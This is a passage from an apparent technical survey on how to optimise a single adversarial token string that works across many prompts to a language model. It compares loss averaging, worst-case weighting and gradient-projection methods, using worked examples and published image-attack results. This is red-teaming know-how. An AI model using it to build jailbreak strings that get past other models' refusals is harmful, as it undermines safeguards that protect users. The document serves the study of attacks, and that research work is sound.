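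Averaging over more requests can't stop the string from relying on features that all four source models share but other models lack. Once the easy reductions in the loss have been made, further reductions may come increasingly from such features. The result concerns transfer between models and doesn't show that long runs make a string less effective on held-out requests to the same model.

### What averaging can't fix

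These repairs don't remove the conflict between prompts. Scaling changes how much each gradient counts, and momentum and aggregation give a better estimate of the sum, but the opposing parts of the gradients still cancel. If two prompts need opposite changes to the same token, a larger batch or a smoother gradient won't produce a token that works for both.

A low average loss also doesn't guarantee a high success rate. Suppose one string has a loss of 1.0 on each of four prompts, and another has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.9, which average 1.05. The first string has the lower average, but it gives every target a probability of 0.37 and may succeed on none of them. The second gives three targets a probability of 0.90. Ho and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between models. Their loss on Gemma levelled off about a hundred times higher than on Llama, yet the string still worked on 90.8% of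 unseen documents.

Giving every prompt equal weight also lets a majority override a minority. With two prompts, a step against the sum of the unit-scaled gradients never raises either loss, but with three it can. Suppose the scaled gradients are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). A step of length 1 lowers the first two losses by 0.89 each and raises the third by 0.45. If the third prompt had as much weight as the other two together, a step of the same length would lower all three losses by 0.32.

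## Should the hardest prompts count for more?

In the last example, doubling the weight on the third prompt turned a step that harmed it into one that helped all three. Worst-case weighting, also called min-max optimisation, automatically gives the most weight to the prompts with the highest losses. Researchers have tested it mainly on images, where it did well on small groups but often did worse than equal weights on larger ones.

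### From the average loss to the worst loss

Imagine an opponent who sees the current string and chooses the weights so as to make the weighted loss as large as possible. The search then looks for the string that does best against this opponent:

$$\min_{s}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(s), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

With weights like these, the sum is a weighted average of the losses, so it can't exceed the largest loss. The opponent makes the two equal by putting all the weight on the prompt with the highest loss. The problem is therefore the same as minimising the highest loss in the batch, or finding the lowest level that no prompt's loss exceeds.

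*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to adversarial images and reports that putting all the weight on the highest loss makes the optimisation unstable and the result less general. For example, if two prompts have losses of 5.0 and 4.9, the first gets all the weight, so the next step is free to raise the second loss. If that loss reaches 5.1, all the weight moves to the second prompt.

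Their remedy is a penalty for moving away from equal weights, with a strength γ:

$$\min_{s}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(s) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_i-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2$$

Setting the slope with respect to the weights to zero gives the opponent's new best choice, where ℓ̄ is the average loss:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\gamma}$$

If this formula makes any weight negative, that weight becomes zero and the others shrink so that the total is still 1. For two prompts with losses of 10 and 2, the weights are:

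| Penalty strength γ | Weight on the loss of 10 | Weight on the loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A weak penalty gives the worst case and a very strong one gives the average. In between, as long as no weight has reached zero, substituting the formula into the objective gives the average loss plus 1/(2γ) times the sum of squared differences from that average. The search therefore minimises the average loss and the spread of losses together.

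The right penalty strength, γ, depends on the number of prompts in the batch, n. A weight first reaches zero when a prompt's loss is γ/n below the average. With γ = 16, that gap is 8 for two prompts but only 0.8 for 20, so the same penalty brings a large batch much closer to counting only the hardest prompt.

### Average loss, worst loss and number of successes

Suppose both prompts have a loss of 8, and the string works on a prompt when that prompt's loss is below 3. The search can choose between swap b from the earlier table, which lowers each loss by 1, and a new swap e, which lowers the first prompt's loss by 6 and raises the second's by 2.

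| Swap | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Average loss | Worst loss | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| e | 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 1 |

e is better on average, and b is better in the worst case. With the penalty, b scores 7 and e scores 6 + 16/γ for any γ of at least 8, so b has the better (lower) score whenever γ is below 16.

If the search stops here, e is better because it makes the string work on one prompt, while b leaves it working on neither. If five more swaps like b are available, both losses fall to 2 and the string works on both prompts. Choosing b is therefore a bet that the search can bring every prompt's loss below the threshold.

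Here, the string with the better average also succeeds on more prompts, but this isn't always true. In the four-prompt example from the previous section, the string that may succeed on no prompt has both a better average and a better worst case than the one that probably succeeds on three.

Focusing on the hardest prompts works badly when one of them is nearly impossible. Take the middling and stubborn prompts from the earlier section, with target probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, and suppose that each swap can raise the log-odds by 1 on the first or by 0.2 on the second. Three swaps would bring the middling prompt to a probability of 0.95. A search that optimises only the worst case works on the stubborn prompt instead, and ten swaps raise that prompt's probability to only 0.007.

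### The alternating algorithm

Wang and colleagues alternate between two small steps. First they hold the weights fixed and adjust the perturbation to lower the weighted loss, bringing it back to the permitted size if necessary. Then they hold the perturbation fixed and adjust the weights to raise the penalised objective. Most of the computation goes into the gradients of the separate losses, which optimising the plain average also requires.

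In an example of the weight update, two prompts have losses that stay at 10 and 2, γ is 16 and the step size is 0.05. The weights start at 0.5 each. The initial slopes are 10 and 2, so the first step adds 0.5 and 0.1, giving 1.0 and 0.6. Subtracting 0.3 from each makes the weights sum to 1 again, at 0.7 and 0.3. The next round gives 0.74 and 0.26, and later rounds approach the 0.75 and 0.25 in the table above.

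This gradual adjustment suits images better than text. An image attack takes many small steps, so the weights can respond before a loss has risen far, but a token swap makes the whole change at once. In the choice between b and e, both losses start at 8, so the weights are equal and the weighted losses are 7 for b and 6 for e. The search takes e, which a worst-case rule should reject, and the second prompt gains weight only afterwards. To choose b, the search would have to compute the weights separately for each candidate swap.

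### The convergence guarantee and token strings

Using an existing theorem, Wang and colleagues show that their algorithm approaches a first-order stationary point, where no small change to the perturbation or the weights improves its own side of the problem. Halving their measure of the remaining gap takes twice as many rounds. *A Unified Single-loop Alternating Gradient Projection Algorithm* (2020) gives a guarantee for a similar method, in which halving the gap takes about four times as many steps. Neither result guarantees the best possible perturbation.

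*Hybrid Block Successive Approximation for One-Sided Non-Convex Min-Max Problems* (2019) describes the general class of problem. The objective can have many dips and bumps as a function of the perturbation, but it must be differentiable, and it must be strongly concave in the weights, meaning it curves downwards like a dome. The sets of permitted values must be convex. The penalty provides the curvature, since the weighted loss alone is linear in the weights.

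A set is convex if every blend of two permitted points is also permitted. A blend of two faint image patterns is another faint pattern, but no token lies halfway between "river" and "seven", so the set of strings isn't convex. The theorem also requires each loss to be smooth, with slopes that change at a limited rate, and steps short enough for that rate. A language model's loss may be smooth over blends of tokens, but a string search can only try actual strings and can't make a token swap smaller. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to string search, though the formula for the weights still holds for any fixed string.

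These conditions still apply when gradients aren't available. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, estimate the gradients by comparing losses at nearby points. Their proof assumes a smooth objective and convex sets, and it guarantees only that the method gets close to a stationary point. They tested it by optimising one perturbation for two classes of photographs and two classifiers, which gave four losses to balance. The final losses were slightly worse than with true gradients. Updating the weights by one step per round was slower at first than solving for them exactly, but the final results were almost the same.

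### One perturbation for a group of images

The experiment closest to optimising a shared string used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues randomly divided 10,000 test images from each dataset into groups of 2, 4, 5 or 10 and looked for one perturbation per group. They measured the share of images whose label changed and the share of groups in which every label changed. This table shows averages over the four classifiers they tested on each dataset.

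| Dataset and group size | Whole groups fooled, equal weights | Whole groups fooled, worst-case weights | Images fooled, equal weights | Images fooled, worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, 4 | 41.0% | 55.1% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| MNIST, 5 | 26.4% | 38.5% | 65.3% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 81.3% | 84.2% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 54.4% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 86.7% |
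| CIFAR-10, 5 | 42.5% | 54.1% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 9.1% | 17.5% | 72.0% | 68.3% |

Worst-case weighting fooled more whole groups for every classifier and group size, including MNIST groups of 10. Its effect on the number of images fooled was mixed. For CIFAR-10 groups of five, the share of images fooled rose by about one percentage point while the share of whole groups fooled rose by almost 12 points, so the gain came mostly from spreading the successes more evenly.

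In groups of 10, that evenness could reduce the total number of images fooled. On the GoogLeNet classifier, worst-case weighting raised the number of fully fooled groups from 4 to 24 out of 1,000, but it fooled about 1,350 fewer images. Wang and colleagues list this as a 600% improvement because they report relative gains in the number of fully fooled groups.

The paper's three headline gains, 17.48%, 35.21% and 9.39%, are also relative, and all three are for CIFAR-10. Only the 35.21% gain is for one perturbation applied to many images. It is the average gain across the four classifiers on groups of five images, where the share of groups fooled rose from 42.5% to 54.1%. The 17.48% gain is for altering one image to fool four classifiers at once, and the 9.39% gain is for altering one image so that it still fools a classifier after flipping, cropping and brightness changes.

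The test with several classifiers shows that worst-case weighting helps most when the easy targets have margin to spare. In one MNIST comparison, equal weights left two of the four classifiers almost completely fooled, while the other two still labelled 41% and 35% of the altered images correctly. Worst-case weighting cut the accuracy of those harder two to 7% and 6%, and the first two recovered only slightly, to 2.5% and 0.4%. The share of images that fooled all four rose from 48% to 90%. The easy prompts in a batch may not have margin to spare.

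In the experiments on groups, the researchers scored each perturbation on the same images they had used to find it, so the results don't show how well the perturbations work on held-out images.

### The weights as a measure of difficulty

The final weights also show which images made the group hardest to attack. Wang and colleagues compared the weights in groups of five digits with two measures of how hard each image was to attack alone, both based on the smallest perturbation that changed its label. In one group of zeros, all the weight went to the fifth image, which was the hardest by both measures. It needed a perturbation of 0.199, compared with 0.073 to 0.167 for the others. The researchers found that heavily weighted digits were usually clear and bold.

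The match is good but not exact. In one group of eights, the largest weight, 0.59, went to an image that needed a perturbation of 0.161 on its own, while an image that needed 0.170 got no weight. The weights depend on the losses under the shared perturbation, so an image that is hard to attack alone can get little weight if a perturbation that works on the others also works on it. Weights on prompts would likewise measure difficulty relative to the rest of the batch.

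### A retest with larger groups

Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, repeated the group experiment on classifiers trained to resist adversarial images, using groups of up to 20 images. A perturbation almost never fooled the classifier on every image in a group, so they compared the share of images on which it succeeded. The table below gives the results for the ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10. The last column shows their own method, which shifts weight towards images on which the perturbation has not yet succeeded.

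| Images per group | Equal weights | Worst-case weights | More weight on images not yet fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 50.1% | 48.0% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 33.7% | 39.3% |
| 12 | 27.4% | 20.5% | 35.0% |
| 16 | 25.5% | 15.7% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 24.3% | 14.7% | 30.1% |

Worst-case weighting did much better than equal weights for groups of four and much worse for groups of 12 or more. The pattern was similar on the VGG16 classifier, but on EfficientNet worst-case weighting did worse at every group size. Bui and colleagues attribute its weakness to concentrating on the worst case at the expense of the other images. Their penalty may also have contributed, because they used the same strength for every group size, which, by the formula above, brings larger groups closer to the pure worst case.

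The retest did support worst-case weighting for fooling several classifiers at once. With four different classifiers and the standard classification loss, worst-case weighting raised the share of images that fooled all four to 35.8%, from 28.2% with equal weights. The retest paper's own method reached 38.0%.

### Loss is an imperfect guide to success

Bui and colleagues also question whether weights should depend on the loss. When they compared classifiers under the standard loss, a higher loss did not reliably go with a higher attack success rate. It did under a loss based on the gap between the scores for the correct class and its nearest rival. A method that balances losses can therefore give extra weight to a classifier that is already fooled.

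Their alternative checks directly which images the perturbation has fooled. It starts from the weights that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible, the same average used to test for Pareto stationarity. It then adds a penalty that pushes the weights on fooled images towards zero, but usually not all the way, whereas the loss floor in the previous section ignores a prompt completely once its loss is low enough. However, on EfficientNet with CIFAR-10, the alternative did worse than equal weights for every group size from eight upwards.

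The starting weights might not suit prompts. The shortest average tends to give more weight to short gradients, and in the groups that Bui and colleagues examined closely, the shortest gradients belonged to images not yet fooled. But a prompt that already produces the target text also has a very short gradient, so the same rule could favour prompts on which the attack already works. The penalty on successes would have to correct this. Success is also harder to check with text, because judging a chat model's reply usually means generating and reading it, whereas an image classifier's label shows at once whether the attack worked.

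### Tests on text

Searches for adversarial strings have mostly kept the plain average of the loss over prompts. *Breadth Beats Depth*, from September 2026, scores a string by its average loss over the training requests. Nobody seems to have published a test of worst-case weights for one adversarial string across a batch of prompts.

The nearest experiment on text, *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025), has a harmless goal. It searched for one readable instruction that would make a model do well at tasks such as translation, formal rewriting and debugging code. It scored each instruction by its worst expected performance over a range of input distributions close to the one used for evaluation. Li reports improvements that held across several ways of defining that range. The method models how performance varies between instructions instead of following gradients over tokens, so it doesn't test what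 happens when gradients conflict.

Other work on language models applies such weights to training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives harder adversarial examples more weight when training a model to resist attacks, and limits how far the weights can move from equal. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives more weight to groups of prompts on which the model does poorly, with a cap to keep training stable. Both update the model's parameters in small steps, so neither has to choose between whole token swaps.

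## Does removing the conflicting part of the gradients help?

Averaging and worst-case weighting set how much each prompt's gradient counts. Researchers in multi-task learning have also tried to remove the conflict, either by altering the gradients before adding them or by choosing a step that doesn't conflict with any task's gradient. These methods spread progress more evenly across tasks but reduce the total somewhat. They helped in one test on an image patch, but in network training a well-tuned plain sum often works just as well. Nobody seems to have published a test of them in a gradient-guided search for a token string.

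### Subtracting the part that opposes another gradient

The simplest method is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", which Yu and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper. It compares gradients in pairs. If the cosine between two gradients is negative, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$$

It treats g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁, and adds the two results. If the cosine is zero or positive, it leaves both gradients unchanged.

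For the worked pair, g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−2, 1), the dot product is −5 and the squared lengths are 10 and 5. Removing the conflicting parts gives g₁′ = (3, 1) + 1 × (−2, 1) = (1, 2) and g₂′ = (−2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (−0.5, 1.5). Because g₁′ is at right angles to g₂, a small step in the direction opposite to g₁′ doesn't change the second loss. The sum of g₁′ and g₂′ is (0.5, 3.5), and a step of length 1 in the direction opposite to this sum lowers the losses by 1.41 and 0.71.

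### Taking the shortest weighted average

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) considers every weighted average of the gradients with no negative weights. Together these averages form the gradients' convex hull, which for two gradients is the straight line between their tips. MGDA steps against the shortest vector in the hull. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018), which applies the method to neural networks, notes that two tasks have an exact solution. The weight on g₁ is

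$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}$$

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. For the worked pair it is 10/25 = 0.4, which gives the vector (0, 1) from the earlier test for Pareto stationarity. A step of length 1 against it lowers both losses by 1.

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) derives the same shortest vector by looking for the step that most improves whichever objective gains least, with a penalty on long steps. MGDA is therefore a worst-case method too, but its worst case is the prompt that would improve least in the next step, whereas in min-max weighting it is the prompt with the highest current loss. The method that Bui and colleagues tested on groups of images starts from MGDA's weights.

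### Staying close to the average

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits how far the step can stray from the average gradient g₀. It chooses the vector d that solves

$$\max_{d}\ \min_{i}\ g_i \cdot d \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

Here gᵢ · d is the predicted fall in loss i for a step against d. The setting c limits how far d can be from the average gradient, as a fraction of that gradient's length. With c = 0, the method is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows it approaches MGDA.

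For the worked pair, g₀ is (0.5, 1). The best d is (0.25, 1.125) at c = 0.25, and by c = 0.5 it points in the same direction as MGDA's vector. The next table compares steps of length 1, including the one from unit scaling in the section on averaging.

| Method | Weights on g₁ and g₂ | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 50%, 50% | −2.24 | 0 | −2.24 |
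| CAGrad, c = 0.25 | 44%, 56% | −1.63 | −0.54 | −2.17 |
| PCGrad | 43%, 57% | −1.41 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| Unit scaling | 41%, 59% | −1.21 | −0.86 | −2.07 |
| MGDA | 40%, 60% | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Every method in the table amounts to a weighted sum of the two original gradients. Shifting weight towards the second prompt divides the improvement more evenly between the prompts but makes the total improvement smaller, because the plain sum of the gradients lowers the summed loss at least as much as any other step of the same length.

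Removing the conflict reduces total progress only slightly here because the gradients have similar lengths. If the first gradient is made three times as long, the plain sum changes the two losses by −9.30 and +1.24, PCGrad changes them by −5.69 and −0.32, and MGDA changes each by −1.34. MGDA then makes two-thirds less total progress than the plain sum because it puts 84% of the weight on the shorter gradient.

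### A patch that has to work at several steps

The clearest gain from projection comes from *DRIFT*, the August 2026 study of image patches that disrupt a robot. The patch is a small sticker in view of the robot's wrist camera. The control model refines random noise into a movement over ten steps. *DRIFT* optimises the patch to make the model's output at chosen steps differ as much as possible from its output without the patch. Each chosen step adds one objective, and all the objectives depend on the same pixels.

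The paper's survival ratio has the same formula as the surviving fraction. When the patch targets all ten steps, the gradients for the first and last steps have a cosine similarity of about −0.35. Success in this table means the robot failed a task it could otherwise complete.

| Steps targeted | Survival ratio, plain sum | Survival ratio, PCGrad | Success, plain sum | Success, PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
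| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 14.9% | 30.9% |

With five steps, projection recovered everything the plain sum had lost. With ten steps, it doubled the success rate, but the patch still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

The smaller gains may partly be luck. In a separate test over four sets of tasks, the plain sum averaged 77.5% at three steps instead of 92%, and on one set the standard deviation across random seeds was 27.7 points.

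The rise in the survival ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks. For the worked pair, recalculating the ratio from the projected gradients raises it from 0.41 to 0.93, but the predicted fall in the total loss shrinks from 2.24 to 2.12. After projection, the ratio measures how well the altered gradients agree, while the original objectives still conflict as much as before.

A patch that targeted only the first step, without projection, worked better than projection. It succeeded 99.8% of the time because an early error carries through the later steps. The same shortcut works for a batch of prompts only if a string found on one prompt also works on the rest, and how well strings transfer varies greatly between models.

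### When the order of the projections matters

With more than two gradients, PCGrad compares each one with all the others in random order and removes the opposing part whenever it finds a conflict. This can protect a minority of prompts whose gradients conflict with the rest. In the earlier example with scaled gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the plain sum lowered the first two losses by 0.89 each and raised the third by 0.45, while PCGrad lowers all three, by 0.42, 0.42 and 0.21.

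But a later projection can undo an earlier one. Suppose three gradients are at 120 degrees to each other. If we remove from the first the part that opposes the second, the result still opposes the third. Removing the part that opposes the third then leaves a vector that opposes the second again.

No direction lowers all three losses at this point, since the gradients add up to zero. A method that never raised any prompt's loss would stop here. PCGrad stops for only two of the eight possible combinations of projection orders. For the other six, a step of length 1 lowers one loss by 0.87, raises another by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. Which loss rises depends on the randomly chosen orders.

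The result also depends on whether the method alters both gradients or only one. If we leave g₁ of the worked pair unchanged and project only g₂, the first and second losses change by −2.83 and +0.71. If we leave g₂ unchanged and project only g₁, they change by 0 and −1.58.

Bohn, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning*, use this choice to weight tasks. Their method picks one task at random, keeps its gradient whole and removes the part of any other gradient that conflicts with it. Tasks with a larger share of the total loss are more likely to be picked, so the method works like worst-case weighting that applies only when gradients conflict. On a driving model that detects objects and maps the road, it improved the detection score by up to 4.6% and the mapping score by up to 3.2% compared with uniformly random projection. The gain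 on a face photograph dataset was smaller.

### What the guarantees cover

Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad minimises the total loss on two tasks if both losses are convex, the gradient of the total loss changes at a limited rate, and the steps are short enough. The exception is when the two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Both projections are then zero and the method stops, even if it has not reached the minimum. They argue that random variation between batches makes this unlikely in practice.

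Another of their theorems gives conditions under which a single PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than a plain step. The gradients must be strongly opposed and very unequal in length, the curvature must be high, and the step must be long. The worked pair doesn't meet these conditions because its gradients are too similar in length. If the first gradient is tripled, the lengths differ enough, but the curvature along the step must also be at least 96% of the maximum the smoothness condition allows.

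The two theorems can't both apply to the same step. The convergence theorem requires a step size of at most 1/L, where L is the maximum rate at which the gradient can change, while the theorem comparing projection with a plain gradient step requires at least 2/L. Where the curvature is constant, a plain step that long doesn't lower the total loss. So the second theorem shows that projection can beat a plain step that overshoots, but not that it can beat a well-chosen one.

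MGDA evens out the gains from each step, but it cannot correct an existing imbalance because it stops at the first Pareto stationary point it reaches. In the one-parameter example with losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)², every θ between 0 and 1 is Pareto stationary. MGDA and PCGrad therefore both stay at θ = 0.9 if they start there, where the two losses are 0.405 and 0.005. Gradient descent on the plain sum of the losses moves to θ = ½, where both losses are 0.125.

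CAGrad doesn't have this problem. Liu and colleagues prove that when c is below 1, it converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero, provided that the gradients change at a limited rate. That point may not be the minimum, and none of these proofs covers a search that swaps whole tokens.

### The case for a plain sum

Methods that alter gradients need each task's gradient separately, so the compute they use in network training grows with the number of tasks, as *PiKE* and others point out. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that computing separate gradients for two tasks slowed training from about 12 steps a second to about 5. With the same amount of compute, training a larger model on a weighted sum of the task losses gave better results.

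This objection matters less for adversarial strings. Zou and colleagues already computed each prompt's gradient separately to clip it, and a first check for conflict between every pair in a batch of 25 takes only 300 dot products. Most of the compute in such a search goes to running the model on candidate swaps.

More seriously, the extra effort may bring no benefit. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and Chinese and plotted the curve of best trade-offs they could reach with fixed weights on the two losses. PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods all gave results on that curve. In most runs, the weights these methods implied hardly changed during training, so they behaved like fixed weights.

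Xin and colleagues also suggest why earlier papers had reported gains. When researchers try only a few learning rates, the choice of which ones to try affects the result far more than the random seed does. In their test, it produced a standard deviation six to seven times as large. A new method can therefore look better just because the learning rates tried for it happened to be better.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, also found that no specialised method consistently beat the plain sum with equal weights across image tasks and simulated control tasks. The differences either were not statistically significant or disappeared once the plain sum had standard safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They suggest that the specialised methods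 had helped mainly by reducing overfitting.

Newer results partly contradict this. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) found that the plain sum did about as well as the specialised methods on two similar tasks, where those methods gave each task a weight close to 50%. On street scenes, the plain sum fell behind only when they added a third task, and fell further behind when they increased the number of object classes. Well-chosen fixed weights remained competitive. Their paper describes PCGrad as favouring the shortest gradients and MGDA the longest, but the worked example with a pair of gradients, one of them tripled, shows the opposite.

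A batch of prompts partly resembles both cases. The prompts share a goal, as similar tasks do, but there are many of them and some are much harder than others.

The most direct test of whether conflict matters comes from Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*. They trained a small model 63 times, with different methods, data mixtures and seeds, both to answer questions about coloured grids and to generate grids from descriptions. Measures of how far the gradients opposed each other during training did not reliably predict the final score. Removing more of the conflict also left the score flat.

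The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.814 for the plain sum, 0.820 for PCGrad, 0.818 for CAGrad and 0.694 for MGDA. MGDA gives more weight to short gradients, which fits its low score. The model had nearly mastered generation, and under the plain sum the generation gradient ended up about a fortieth as long as the understanding gradient. MGDA scored 1.000 on generation but only 0.389 on understanding, compared with 0.630 for the plain sum. In a string search, this would correspond to preserving success on the prompts that already work while neglecting the rest. The experiment used an artificial task and a very small model, so it doesn't show what happens in larger ones.

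### Changing the objective instead

Projection removes little when gradients are nearly perpendicular. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) makes this point about a larger model that reads and generates images, where PCGrad's update was almost identical to the plain sum. PCGrad would also change nothing for the 25 perpendicular gradients in the section on gradient conflict, even though most of their combined length cancels.

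Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* that in such cases it is better to choose objectives whose gradients agree. They wanted to protect photographs of faces by adding one faint pattern that would spoil the results of several AI image editors. The gradients of the editors' own losses with respect to the pixels were nearly perpendicular. So they chose an unrelated guide image and changed each photograph to bring its internal features in every editor closer to those of the guide image. They scaled each editor's gradient to unit length before adding the gradients together.

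The table shows how similar the edited photographs were with and without the protection. Lower scores mean better protection. Each pair of columns comes from one pattern optimised against two editors.

| Method | Diffusion model | GAN | Diffusion model | VQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the editors' losses | 0.681 | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.796 |
| PCGrad | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.654 | 0.818 |
| Shared feature target | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.744 |

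PCGrad was slightly better than the plain sum in three columns and worse in the fourth. The feature target was clearly better in all four. It was also faster, taking about 2 seconds per image, compared with more than 15 for projection, though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere report about 5 seconds for 40 rounds of their method. The comparison changes both the objective and the scaling of the gradients, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better agreement.

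The conflict in this study was between models rather than between prompts, but a string search could also target something internal that its prompts share. The refusal direction is an obvious candidate, but Ball and colleagues gained little by rewarding a larger push away from it.

### What projection would change in a token search

A greedy token search uses gradients only to propose swaps, as *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes. Projecting out the conflicting part of the gradients could therefore change which swaps reach the shortlist, but not how the search chooses between them.

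We can apply it to the four-swap example from the section on gradient conflict. The predicted changes for swaps a to d were (−4, −1, +2, −2) for prompt 1 and (+3, −1, −3, +1) for prompt 2. Only swap b is predicted to help both prompts.

| Swap | Plain sum | PCGrad | Plain sum, prompt 1 tripled | PCGrad, prompt 1 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | −1.19 | −9 | −3.49 |
| b | −2 | −3.71 | −4 | −7.61 |
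| c | −1 | −2.33 | +3 | −4.03 |
| d | −1 | −1.57 | −5 | −3.67 |

When the two prompts' predictions are similar in size, swap b ranks first with or without projection. When the predictions for prompt 1 are three times as large, b ranks third under the plain sum and first under PCGrad. Unit scaling is simpler and gives the same order as PCGrad. Neither method makes a difference if the shortlist has room for all four swaps.

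After projection, the scores also no longer predict changes in loss. With the original numbers, swap a scores −0.04 in prompt 2's projected list, although it would raise that prompt's loss by 3. PCGrad protects both prompts only if the optimiser moves along the whole combined vector, which here would mean a blend of all the swaps. A token search makes one swap without the others that would have offset its harm. If b were not available, PCGrad would rank c first, although c raises the loss on prompt 1 by 2.

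PCGrad also has to start from the corrected gradients. The raw gradients in that example have a misleading cosine of +0.92, so PCGrad would leave them unchanged.

These are predictions from toy numbers, and there appears to be no direct test of PCGrad, MGDA or CAGrad on the gradients of several prompts in a token search. The nearest experiment is *MORL-Prompt* (2024), which used MGDA to balance several goals while training a model that writes prompts for another model. MGDA adjusted the weights of the prompt-writing model, using gradients estimated from sampled outputs, so it did not involve choosing between token swaps. According to a later paper by Darshan and Divekar, MGDA balanced the goals less well than multiplying the rewards.

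### Interference in the finished text

The later paper, *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, May 2026), shows that conflict can remain even when nothing goes wrong during optimisation. Darshan and Divekar optimised the instructions for an AI judge, a language model that scores other texts. The judge rated news summaries from 1 to 5 on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency, and they measured how well its scores matched the rankings of human experts.

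Their method uses language models in place of numerical gradients. One model criticises the judge's scores, another turns the criticism into suggested edits, and a third rewrites the instructions. Written suggestions have no length or angle, so PCGrad and MGDA can't be applied to them.

When one model suggested edits for all four criteria together, its suggestions became vaguer. Another language model rated how closely each set of suggestions focused on one criterion, and the average fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. The rewriting model followed the suggestions closely in every version, so the suggestions lost focus before the rewriting. This interference during optimisation resembles the way parts unique to one gradient disappear when gradients are summed.

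Darshan and Divekar tested for interference in the finished text by optimising instructions for each criterion separately, so that no feedback was mixed, and then putting the best ones into a single prompt. The average rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.305 to 0.220, below the 0.284 from the original prompt, which just asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The correlation for consistency fell from 0.363 to 0.105, while the one for relevance rose from 0.168 to 0.257.

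The same could happen in an adversarial string. Suppose the first half of a string works well on geography questions and the second half on requests for birthday messages. Both halves appear in every prompt and compete for the model's attention, so the whole string may do worse on each kind of prompt than the relevant half alone. Projection adjusts the gradients at the current string, one step at a time, so it can't ensure that pieces that help different groups of prompts will still work together.

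## Which prompts should be in the batch, and how many?

Similar prompts have gradients that agree more, so it is easier to find a string that works on all of them, but that string may work only on prompts of that kind. Finding a string for a varied batch is harder, but the batch's average gradient is a better guide to what all prompts have in common.

The example with shared and private parts shows both effects. Each gradient has a shared part of length 1, a topic part of length 3 that is the same for all prompts on a topic, and an individual part of length 4, all at right angles to one another. The gains are the predicted falls in loss for a step of length 1 against the batch's average gradient.

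| Batch of 20 prompts | Surviving fraction | Gain on a new prompt, topic in the batch | Gain on a new prompt, unseen topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic | 0.64 | 3.04 | 0.30 |
| Four topics, five prompts each | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Twenty topics, one prompt each | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The single-topic batch has the least gradient conflict and does best on new prompts about that topic, but it does worst on prompts about other topics.

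Similar prompts avoid conflict only if the string must have the same effect on each. *Semantic Router* (2025) looked for a single frame of pixels that makes a model describe one kind of image with one chosen sentence and another kind with a different sentence. Suppose two images differ by 0.1, and the model's internal representations must differ by 2 to produce the two sentences. With the frame added, the model then has to magnify the difference 20 times. If it can magnify differences at most 10 times, no frame will work. Two nearly identical prompts with different target texts would pose the same problem, whereas paraphrases with a single target text avoid it.

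### Forcing one reply to any question

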